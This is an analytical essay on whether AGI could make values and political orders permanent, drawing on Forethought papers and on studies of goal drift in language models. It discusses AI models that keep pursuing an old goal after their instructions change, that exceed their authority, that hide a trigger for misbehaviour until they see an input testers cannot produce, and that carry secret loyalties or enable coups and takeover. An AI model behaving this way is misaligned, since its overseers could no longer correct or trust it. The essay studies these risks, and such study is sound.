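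Even an arrangement that stops competition has to last. Assadi observes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time Earth will remain habitable. Competition would then resume, though choices made in the meantime might already have changed who was competing.

### Technological discovery

Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that if scientific and technological work doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A basic capability is something general, like flight, rather than a particular design of aircraft. The idea behind the conjecture is that a society's choices about what to research don't change what will work. Different histories may make their discoveries in different orders, but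 if the conjecture is true, all those in which research continues will end with much the same abilities.

Bostrom allowed that the conjecture could be false even if research continued. Some technologies might be possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop. A society might also keep doing research but never develop a particular technology. This might happen, for example, if its scientists settled on an inferior theory, as Mabrok argues scientists can.

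The independent invention of farming and writing is some evidence for the conjecture, though the lack of carts in ancient Mexico shows that an apparently simple step can take a long time. Persistence may make up for a low rate of discovery. If researchers have a 1 per cent chance of finding some technology each century, they will find it within 10,000 years in about 63 per cent of histories, and within 100,000 years in nearly all of them. But this holds only if the chance stays above zero. A world government that banned a line of research could keep the chance at zero for as long as the ban held, and there would be no foreign power to show it what it had missed.

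Even if every surviving civilization ends up with the same abilities, the order of discovery can have permanent effects. Suppose only two inventions remain, a weapon and a defence against it, and each is equally likely to come first. If the weapon comes first, it has a one in five chance of destroying civilization before anyone invents the defence. Civilization is therefore destroyed in one history in ten, and in the rest it ends up with both inventions.

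The order of discovery also affects who holds power. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, because Britain had it first. He adds that if one nuclear power learned to block missiles before the others did, it might be able to conquer the world. The others might have made the same discovery a decade later, but too late to help them.

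Civilizations with the same abilities can still use them for different ends, and may use them to prevent change. MacAskill points out in his essay on persistent path-dependence for Forethought that new technology has often disrupted the existing order, but would stop doing so at technological maturity. Technological discovery would therefore give civilizations the same abilities, but once discovery was complete, they would lose one of the main forces that might have erased their other differences.

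### Moral reflection

If people with different values tend to agree after enough thought, it matters less who has power when AGI arrives. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that a surprising number of readers of their drafts held a strong version of this view. These readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and bringing it about.

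Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants, offers one reason to expect agreement. Assadi suggests that if reasoning can discover these truths, future people may agree about ethics for the same reason we expect them to agree about physics. Other reasons don't depend on realism. Many political disputes are partly about facts, such as what a policy would do, and better evidence could settle them. People's moral views might also converge once they removed inconsistencies and thought through the consequences.

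MacAskill and Moorhouse are sceptical that people's values will converge. Nearly everyone now agrees that health and wealth are good, but both are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may disappear once people have as much of both as they want and must decide what to use them for. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences both want to cure diseases today. With enough technology, the first might create beings in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would think a poor result.

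They also doubt that past moral progress shows where reflection leads. Values have moved towards liberal democracy in much of the world, but this could have depended on which countries industrialised first and won the major wars. Pressure can also produce agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. In such cases the outcome depends on who was strong enough to apply the pressure.

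MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people may agree today only because nobody has thought very far. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. If reflection is like a random walk, superintelligent advisers could increase disagreement by letting everyone walk further. Reflection erases differences only if it pulls people back towards a common view faster than new ideas push them apart.

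Even if moral realism is true, different histories may not lead to the same end, because people may not act on moral truths. The correct view might seem alien to most of them. If believing a moral claim always motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning claims that would require large sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth and ignore it, just as some people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

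If moral realism is false, there is no common moral truth to find, and people may reflect in different ways, since each has to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far from their present values they are willing to go. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, two people who both come to believe that only pleasure and suffering matter could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind should have them. If resources are almost unlimited, each may think that the other's ideal future wastes nearly all of those resources.

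These objections are strongest against the hope that reflection will lead almost everyone to a nearly perfect future. Weaker convergence could still matter a great deal. If most starting points led to the end of slavery and torture, for example, the starting point would have less influence on the value of the future, even if people never agreed on the best kind of pleasure. The starting point would also lose its influence if everyone converged on the same mistake.

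Wealth and patience might also favour some values over others. As people become richer, they gain less from further spending on themselves, so they may give more to others. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this a real but limited effect. They estimate that billionaires could draw about 800 billion dollars a year from their wealth without reducing it, but give away about 50 billion. People who care about the distant future may save more and gradually control a larger share of resources. But patient people can be selfish or wrong, and their saving will have little effect if the main decisions come before the savings have grown much.

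Trade could improve many futures even if people disagreed about values. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could have the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, but only if both had some power when they made the bargain and neither could threaten the other into giving up its share. The outcome would therefore still depend on who had power at the start.

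### Do language models converge on the same values?

Some evidence of convergence comes from AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of possible outcomes, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models had preferences more similar to one another.

The models had learned from much of the same text, and companies had then trained many of them to behave in similar ways. Better models may have converged on similar values because they absorbed this common material more fully, not because capability reliably leads minds to the same values. In that case, different material would have given them different values.

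The models could also appear to converge even if their underlying preferences stayed the same. Suppose each model's answers reflect preferences that all the models share, plus its own random errors. If the errors vary as much as the preferences do, the correlation between two models' answers is 0.5. If more capable models have errors with only a quarter of that variance, the correlation rises to 0.8. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models chose more consistently, as we would expect if their errors were smaller.

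The 2025 result is compatible with moral convergence but gives it little support, because shared training explains it at least as well. To separate the effects of reflection from those of shared training, researchers would need capable models that had learned from very different texts and been trained differently afterwards. If these models' values became more alike as the models improved, that would be much better evidence of convergence, although the texts might still have a common human origin.

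### Extinction

A constant risk of extinction eventually brings every history to the same end. If that risk is one in a thousand per century, a civilization has about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving a million years. Survival is a lasting alternative to extinction only if people can keep reducing the risk fast enough, as with the switching rates that halve every century.

Histories that are certain to end the same way can still differ in value. If the constant risk of civilization ending were one in two thousand per century instead of one in a thousand, civilization would last twice as long on average, and twice as many people might live. Early choices could therefore still affect the value of everything before the end. Calling a process ergodic can teach us only so much, because people may care about the whole history and not just where it ends.

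Human extinction might not end civilization here either. In the same essay for Forethought, MacAskill says he thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would develop a technological civilization in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth will remain habitable. If that didn't happen, or if all life on Earth died, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent.

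If both chances are exactly 50 per cent, our part of the universe stays empty in only a quarter of the cases in which humans die out and other mammals survive. Preventing human extinction would then mostly change who lives here. If the replacements were on average as good as human civilization, preventing human extinction would do about a quarter as much good for the long-run future as it otherwise would. MacAskill similarly estimates a reduction of perhaps 75 per cent.

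These probabilities are his personal judgements and are hard to test. As far as anyone knows, a technological species has evolved only once on Earth, and its members would find that it had evolved however unlikely that was. The two chances are also connected. If intelligence failed to evolve again on Earth, that would suggest it is rare elsewhere too. Suppose intelligence is equally likely to evolve easily or with difficulty, and each kind of replacement has a 90 per cent chance in the first case and a 10 per cent chance in the second. Each then has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that our part of the universe stays empty is 41 per cent, rather than the 25 per cent it would be if the two were independent. MacAskill's figure for aliens may already allow for this, since he gives it for the case in which nothing on Earth replaces us.

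Extinction caused by AI would be different again, because the AI systems would probably build a civilization of their own. MacAskill points out that someone who considers this a disaster for the long-run future must think that an AI civilization would be worse than a human one, not just that a civilization is better than an empty universe. The same reasoning applies if another species or aliens would replace humans. If all intelligent beings converge on the same values, it matters little which of them inherits our part of the universe. Otherwise, human extinction could be a branch point even when a replacement is certain.

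## Whether AI could keep goals unchanged for very long periods

### Why goals have changed so far

Founders of states and religions lose control of what they founded partly because they die, and even a single successor with different views can change its course. In their paper for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power for other reasons first.

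People's goals also change during their lives, in response to hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this flexibility probably helped our ancestors reproduce, since the goals that served a hungry child would not have served a well-fed adult. New technology changes values too. Farming, for example, brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it.

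Founders can leave written instructions, but later readers decide what those instructions mean. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1791, protects people against unreasonable searches. In 1928, the Supreme Court ruled that tapping a telephone line was not a search. In 1967, it ruled that eavesdropping on a caller in a phone booth was a search. The amendment's wording hadn't changed, and the people who wrote it were no longer alive to say how it should apply to telephones.

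### Storing a mind as data

AGI might make it possible to preserve something that can answer such questions. One route is whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. Another is a new AI system that discusses difficult cases at length with an institution's founders and keeps a large store of data about them. Either could record someone's values in far more detail than a written constitution does. The preserved goal might be to keep decisions democratic, to enforce a ban on certain weapons, or to revere a particular religion. This variety matters for path-dependence because, if only one kind of goal could survive, all histories with lasting institutions would end up much the same.

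The data would also have to survive. Like the two-state world, a stored bit has some chance of flipping, from 0 to 1 or back. In an online reply to a reader of the paper, Finnveden estimated what it would take to keep a petabyte (8 million billion bits) intact for a billion years. He started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, at which each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. At that rate, a typical bit would flip five or six times in a billion years, and the data would turn into noise.

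His remedy is to store each bit several times and reset all its copies to the majority value once a day. With three copies, the majority goes wrong only if two copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of

3 × (1.5 × 10^-11)² ≈ 7 × 10^-22

With five copies, three must flip on the same day, and the probability falls to 10 × (1.5 × 10^-11)³, or about 3 × 10^-32. The table also gives the half-life of the trace, calculated from these rates as it was for the two-state world.

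| Copies of each bit | Chance of a flip per day | Half-life of the trace | Expected wrong bits in a petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10^-11 | 63 million years | about half of them |
| 3 | 7 × 10^-22 | 10^18 years | about 2 million |
| 5 | 3 × 10^-32 | 3 × 10^28 years | 0.0001 |

Strictly, even the bit with five copies is ergodic, because its switching rate isn't zero. But its half-life is about a billion billion times the present age of the universe.

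An earthquake could destroy all five copies of a bit at once if they were in the same building. Finnveden therefore adds whole backups at five sites, which brings the total to 25 petabytes of storage for one petabyte of data. If each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on any day, and people replace it within a day, the chance of losing all five at once in a billion years is about 0.04 per cent. A reader wondered whether this would put a civilization at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. The reply was that only a few crucial files would need such protection, such as the minds of the main decision-makers.

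The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and that someone supplies electricity and new hardware for a billion years. Shared causes of failure are much more dangerous. If a software fault that corrupts every copy has a one in a million chance of occurring each year, the data will last about a million years on average, however many copies there are.

Computers can protect their calculations in a similar way, by running each part on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that the extra hardware needed to keep the overall error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion would therefore only double the extra hardware. This part of their argument is solid, as they say, because it relies on well-understood engineering.

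### Acting on the stored goals

A stored mind has no influence unless someone acts on its answers. Until now, founders of institutions have had to rely on other people, who also want safety, money and status. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI systems could do all the work an institution needs to survive and could have no goals except the institution's own.

Using AI to keep an institution's goals unchanged would require solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has solved it, and the paper acknowledges many arguments that it could be very difficult. But it argues that a lasting institution would need to solve only a fairly easy version. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control minds far more capable than their own. An institution that already dominated the world could also ban rival systems,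 which would let it use slow and expensive methods. Nor would the AI's values have to match the founders' exactly. The founders might still prefer it to an endless line of human heirs, because it would never have to hand over to a successor.

Emulating the founders' brains would transfer their goals in detail, but would copy their selfishness too. If each copy of a person cares most about its own happiness, the copies may come into conflict. They would also keep the human tendency to change their minds.

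The authors think the easier problem is probably solvable, given enough time and investment, but they don't claim that anyone will solve it in time. If AGI becomes widespread before it is solved, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up ruling the world. Such a takeover could be a branch point, but the paper doesn't discuss whether those systems could keep their own goals stable.

### Keeping the institution on course

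Error correction ensures that a computer copies data and runs programs correctly, but an AI's goals could still change as it correctly processes new information. If its goals were stored in a separate file, perhaps as a formula that scores possible outcomes, protecting that file would be enough. Human values, however, seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AGI is similar, its goals may be inseparable from its knowledge, and learning may change both.

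The concepts in a goal can also shift. An AI that protects "people" would have to decide whether the word includes emulated brains, or a thousand copies of one brain. If its understanding of "people" changed, it could behave very differently even if the wording of its goal stayed the same.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can't rule out that individual systems would drift, so they describe how an institution could stay stable even if its parts didn't. When a new kind of case arose, the institution would start up a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needed to know, and follow its verdict. The copy would have had no experiences between being stored and being consulted, so it would have had no chance to drift. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the Constitution.

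His example also shows a potential problem, because the founders disagreed about what the Constitution meant. In 1791, two years after it took effect, Hamilton argued that it allowed a national bank and Madison argued that it didn't. In 1816, Madison, by then president, signed the charter of a second national bank. An institution that wanted to preserve the founders' intentions would have to decide which founders' minds to store, at what age, and whose view would prevail. Lock-in would still be possible, but these choices could affect every later verdict.

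A restarted mind would also have to learn about a world it had never seen, and whoever briefed it might influence its answer. The paper suggests briefing several copies in different ways, letting some advise on how to brief the others, and then having them all discuss the case. For routine work, the institution could often reset its AI systems to a well-tested state. AI systems doing research or engineering would need to remember more, so copies that had spent less time on the subject would supervise them and approve each new idea or design.

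Tests could reveal drift, but an AI might pass every test and still behave badly in a situation the testers couldn't create. For example, it could wait to misbehave until it saw the two prime factors of a particular huge number. The AI could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers couldn't produce them, because factoring such a number can be practically impossible. The authors mainly propose supervising the AI whenever such an unprecedented input appears, and inspecting its internal computations for signs of what it intends. They think an institution willing to pay for it could more likely than not build AGI that is transparent enough, though they acknowledge significant uncertainty.

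### Flaws that every copy shares

The institution could remove random drift by asking many AI systems to judge a case independently and taking a majority vote. If each judge has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, three judges reach a wrong verdict 2.8 per cent of the time, and 21 judges about once in 740,000 cases. But this works only if their errors are independent. If all the judges make the same mistake in one case in a hundred, voting cannot bring the error rate below 1 per cent.

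A reader of the paper's online version gave an example. Suppose a civilization has permanently adopted hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. One of its AI systems finds an apparently convincing argument for a new kind of artificial mind that would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. But the argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that most of the civilization's AI systems share. The judges all approve, and the civilization fills its part of the universe with minds that produce something other than happiness.

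The civilization could instead adopt one design of mind and refuse to consider any other. But that design might be poor, and another bad argument could still mislead the civilization about how to make more minds like it. One of the paper's authors broadly agreed that any civilization that wants to keep thinking about philosophy faces this problem. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many conditions and having many different people and AI systems review it. He guessed that a competent civilization that cared about the truth would probably succeed, because it's hard to stay wrong forever with unlimited time, great resources and an open mind.

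This answer is reasonable, but it relies on at least some reviewers not sharing the flaw, and it seems weakest for a civilization that has deliberately narrowed the range of minds it allows. However, the objection damages the founders' hopes more than it damages the idea of lock-in, because a civilization that misunderstands its goal in the same way forever is still locked in. Its future would remain open only if the bad arguments its AI systems found were unpredictable and led to very different outcomes.

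In the most extreme versions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, the institution could also protect itself by halting philosophy, and perhaps technological and social progress. They hope that few institutions would choose this. A civilization without new technology might also be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The same reader pointed out that people often need philosophy to decide how to use a new technology safely, so it may be impossible to stop one and continue the other. He also questioned the paper's focus on feasibility, because if the only workable kind of lock-in would waste 99 per cent of what the future could be worth, knowing that would matter more than knowing that lock-in is feasible.

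### Institutions that want to reflect

Many founders would not want to fix their first ideas forever. They might want an institution that changed only through processes they approved of, such as votes or moral reflection. The methods that could preserve a dictator's wishes could also preserve a fair procedure for people to change their minds.

Preserving that procedure doesn't lock in its outcome if the outcome is uncertain. The founders would have ruled out futures in which the procedure ends, but people's eventual choice might remain open for a long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that if reflection leads almost everyone to the same values, their central claim is false of institutions that reflect. Many different values could then remain stable only in institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions.

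Reflection could also lead to lock-in gradually. A group might first prevent war and coups, then spend centuries discussing what it wanted, slowly becoming less likely to change its mind. Its values might not become fixed in any particular year, in which case the branch point would be spread over the whole discussion. The early choice of who took part could matter a great deal.

The authors think it is more likely than not that an institution could eliminate internal drift for practical purposes. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but admit they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilization could achieve that by stagnating. Stability for a trillion years would require space travel and confidence about the distant future of the universe. They still think this is more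 likely than not feasible, if no alien civilization interferes.

### Long lives, designed minds and chosen beliefs

MacAskill describes other ways values could last, some of which don't need a central institution. The simplest is for the people who hold the values to stay alive. New medicine might stop ageing, or people might have their minds emulated. In his example, Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself if he had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s or train an AI that closely imitated him.

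Stalin seems poorly suited to this plan, because each copy would presumably want to be in charge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise this problem of selfish copies in discussing emulations. More generally, an immortal person's goals may change over time. Immortality could make the future depend on who held power at a certain time, but we might be unable to predict what that person would want a million years later.

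Future generations may also be easier to control. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator might then not need spies, because the population would sincerely support him. Values could also become fixed without a dictator if every designer gave new minds the moral views of the time. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works in a similar way, in which case designing minds to agree with us could end that progress.

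Small errors could still accumulate. Suppose that each generation designs the next and passes on 99.99 per cent of its values. With a new generation every 25 years, 99.6 per cent of the original values would remain after a thousand years, but less than 2 per cent after a million. Comparing every generation with a stored original would prevent this build-up. Designed minds would therefore preserve values over very long periods only if the designs were practically perfect or the designers kept returning to the same original.

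People may also change themselves. MacAskill suggests that a religious believer might choose to become incapable of doubt, or a party member might choose permanent loyalty to the party. Pressure from friends and colleagues could spread the practice beyond extremists, for example by pushing people to adopt an unshakeable disgust at certain opinions. Some changes would last because they remove any motive to reverse them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a teacher and to go on wanting this.

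Many people would probably refuse to give up the ability to change their minds. But their refusal would have little effect on the long-run future if the few who accepted held most of the power, which is the case that worries MacAskill. Likewise, immortality and designed minds would have a large effect only if the people who used them held most of the power. None of the three methods protects a ruler from foreign rivals or disasters.

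### How well current systems keep their goals

These arguments concern technologies that don't exist yet. Existing research is more modest and measures how well language models keep to a goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. Each model received standing instructions, called a system prompt, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented three months of trading. The main drift score measured how much less of its budget a model spent on suitable stocks than in a run without pressure, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a score of 0.2. The researchers ran each test with 20 random variations.

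In the first test, the models were shown emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal but never ordered them to adopt it. All four models drifted. With simple instructions, models told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 steps, while those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which reminded the models that this was their only goal, nearly eliminated the drift.

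In a second test, the models first had to pursue profit as a temporary means of reducing emissions, then return to their main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's spending never drifted in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though the model sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks.

Arike and colleagues also tested why the models drifted. When they replaced the temporary phase with a single word fragment repeated to the same total length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. The models seemed to be copying the pattern of their earlier behavior. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence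 suggestive.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and ten runs per test. All the models except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, kept to their goal for 30 steps under pressure, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then showed the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them take over for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version with 32 steps of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others recognised the right goal and spent new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks.

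This result suggests a problem with the plan to restart an original mind for each new case. A fresh copy has not drifted, but it has to learn what happened while it was in storage, and the record could lead it to continue someone else's mistake. If all the judges read the same record, they may make the same error, and a vote won't correct it. The size of this problem seems to depend on the task. Menon and colleagues also had models rank patients in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. Most models that took over from GPT-4o mini in that task recovered, perhaps because it was simpler.

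In another of their tests, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while a version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched. A model's past behaviour can therefore keep it on its first goal as well as draw it away, so the founders of an institution could not rely on this effect to preserve only the goals they wanted.

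Even perfect scores in such tests would be weak evidence about long periods. If none of ten independent runs drifts, the true drift rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Thirty simulated quarters cover only seven and a half years, a tiny fraction of a million years. Both studies also tested only goals that researchers had written into a prompt, while a lasting institution would probably train its goals into its AI systems.

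An AI could also fail an institution without drifting from its goals. It might exceed its authority by pursuing an assigned goal too single-mindedly, and a drift score would not reveal this.

Both studies found drift, which is good evidence that nobody could have used the models tested to build the institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. It is much weaker evidence about what will be feasible later. The experiments tested single models working alone, without the resets, supervisors and votes that the institution would rely on. Companies also design their models mainly to be useful to customers, who want them to adapt to new requests. An institution that put stability first could choose slower, less capable systems and spend decades testing them.

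An institution using AGI to preserve its goals wouldn't need to start with systems that could stay stable for a million years. The first systems would have to be reliable enough to keep the institution running for a few decades while it used AGI to develop better ones. The unreliability of current AI therefore matters most for those first decades. If companies deploy AGI widely while it still exceeds its authority or inherits other systems' mistakes, people may lose control before anyone has time to make it stable.

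## Whether a political order could become impossible to upset

An institution whose goals never drift could still lose power. Conquest, revolt, new technology, natural disasters and leaders' own mistakes have brought down political orders. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) why no emperor or dictator ever managed to keep a society as he wanted it for good. He concluded that technology could remove most of the obstacles, but was much less sure about competition between societies.

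Removing most of these causes would not make a political order permanent. Suppose each of the five has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of ending an order. The order would then last about 200 years on average. With four of the causes gone, it would last about 1,000 years on average, which is still a very short time compared with the millions of years a civilization might survive.

### Conquest

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies destroyed it. In their paper for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also mention a subtler foreign influence, citing Bryan Caplan's argument that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Neither kind of foreign influence could threaten a world government, or one country that dominated all the others.

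AI might give one country a decisive lead over its rivals. Karnofsky thinks that developing advanced AI a few months before anyone else could amount to a lead of several centuries in science and technology. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects growth in AI capability to keep speeding up, which would make small leads decisive. Suppose a country's capability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, and a rival follows the same path a year behind. After 21 months, the leader has doubled its capability three times, while the rival has not yet completed its first doubling. If every doubling took a year, the leader would never be more than twice as capable as its rival.

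This assumes that the rival can't steal the leader's AI, buy access to it, or attack before the gap becomes too wide. The rival would have a strong motive to attack early, so a race for dominance could end in a war that leaves nobody dominant. It also assumes that growth keeps speeding up for long enough, but factories and armies take time to build, however much their designers know.

Conquest could also end without any one power defeating the others. MacAskill suggests that two powers could build all their military and police AI systems to obey a shared treaty, though this would carry the same danger of hidden flaws as Bostrom and Shulman's treaty bots. Such a treaty could preserve a division of power for as long as both sides' systems kept working, even if later leaders on both sides regretted it.

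### Revolts and coups

Some revolts succeed because the army or police join in or stand aside. Others succeed even though the regime's supporters fight back. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that automated forces loyal to the regime would prevent the first kind, and that a large enough advantage in strength would prevent the second.

The same technology could help someone take power in the first place. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. They argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, do without most of these people. Someone might build secret loyalties into AI systems that others then trusted. Senior officials might also get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They consider heads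 of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

Proposed safeguards against a seizure of power include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing the most advanced systems among several groups, and having governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. A plotter now needs many human helpers, which makes seizing power harder. If AI replaced those helpers, these measures would restore some of that protection by again requiring many separate parties to cooperate. They would fail if all the suppliers' systems had the same weakness.

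Automated forces protect whoever controls them, including someone who has only recently seized control. Coups could therefore become more frequent before one of them lasted. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who seizes power through AI has to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. This would end the plotter's rule, but other people might still be unable to change the political order.

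After a successful coup, a regime could have a separate AI system watch each of its subjects. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimated in 2023 that hardware about as powerful as a human brain cost $10 an hour to rent. Watching one person around the clock would therefore cost about $88,000 a year, several times the world's average income per person. Computing prices have fallen at least sixfold per decade, and two more decades at that rate would cut the cost to about $2,400 a year. A dominant regime might not need to watch everyone this closely, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space without permission.

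The paper expresses the least confidence about computer security. A human army rarely changes sides all at once, but one fault in shared software could disable every automated soldier on the same day. Automation might therefore replace frequent small acts of disobedience with a rare failure of the whole system. A regime could reduce this danger by running several unrelated designs, but it would then have to make sure they were all loyal.

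### New technology

The printing press helped Protestantism spread at the expense of an established church. Such surprises would end at technological maturity, when almost nothing would be left to invent. MacAskill compares civilization to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. He also expects the pace of change to slow well before the last discovery.

How long new inventions could threaten a regime depends on the hardest ones to make. Suppose 1,000 inventions that could upset the regime remain, and AI researchers have a 5 per cent chance per year of making each one. About six would remain after a century. But if there were another hundred so difficult that each took 100,000 years on average, one of these would still appear about every thousand years at first. The rulers therefore could not conclude from a thousand years without such an invention that none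 remained.

A political order might become impossible to upset even before technological maturity. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a regime with overwhelming power and as many loyal AI systems as it wanted could usually benefit more from an invention than its weak opponents could. This seems right for better factories or computers, but less convincing for a weapon that lets a few people destroy almost everything, since the regime has more to lose. A regime that feared such a weapon could ban the research that might lead to it, but would then depend on catching every violation.

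### Natural disasters and leaders' mistakes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity, or permanently ending its civilization, this century. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions are dangerous mainly because they could fill the air with enough dust to block sunlight for years. AI systems can't catch human diseases and could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy, and copies in other places could replace any that were lost. In one or two billion years, the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals, so an institution would have to move to last longer than that.

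This is one of the strongest parts of the case for lasting institutions. But protecting an institution does not necessarily protect people. An AI regime founded to look after humanity could survive a ten-year winter that killed everyone.

Better forecasts could help leaders avoid some mistakes. They would help least with chaotic processes, or where all of a leader's AI advisers shared the same flaw. Leaders might also give up power deliberately. Karnofsky notes that most governments today try to improve their societies rather than keep them as they are, though he expects this motive to weaken as less remains to improve.

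MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might hand over power, or spend a long time thinking about what would be good. He thinks a dictator would be less likely to do either than a society with open debate, because nobody could force him to listen to an opposing argument. Ambitious, cruel and narcissistic people are also more likely to become dictators. He gives many examples of rulers trying to eliminate rival beliefs, such as the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 Cathars died, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Such cases are good evidence that many rulers would try to make their values permanent, but weaker evidence that a ruler who faced no threats would never change his mind.

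### The first owners of the stars

If territory became much easier to defend than to capture, a political order could last without any one power dominating the rest. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways around them. MacAskill thinks space settlement might give defenders a lasting advantage, in which case whoever settled a star system first could keep it indefinitely.

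Distance is one reason to expect that a political order could become impossible to upset. An essay extracted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that an invading ship has to slow down when it arrives. The attacker can build machinery at home to launch the ship but can't count on having any at the destination to stop it, so the ship must carry its own braking fuel. If its engine expelled exhaust at 3 per cent of the speed of light, a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed would need a mass of about 28 kilograms when it began braking in order to deliver one kilogram. At half of light speed, it would need a mass of about 90,000 tonnes.

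The essay's argument covers invasion but not destruction. A projectile doesn't need to brake, and one travelling at 99 per cent of light speed from ten light-years away would arrive only about 37 days after the first light from its launch. If the defenders couldn't stop it, the attacker might be able to make them surrender without landing. Space settlements would be safe from such attacks only if they could hide, move, intercept projectiles or threaten to retaliate.

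Research on Earth orbit doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in a war between stars. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* argues that new military technology favours attackers in orbit, while Townsend's *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* calls this a common misperception that encourages arms races. Even a clear answer for satellites a few hundred kilometres up would tell us little about wars across light-years.

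If defenders have a lasting advantage, how people first divide the stars could matter enormously. MacAskill describes several ways to divide them. Under finders keepers, nearly everything would go to the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, and in an auction it would go to the richest. A planned allocation might be fairer, but it could preserve its designers' mistakes. Later trade could change who owned what, but people could trade only with what the first allocation had given them.

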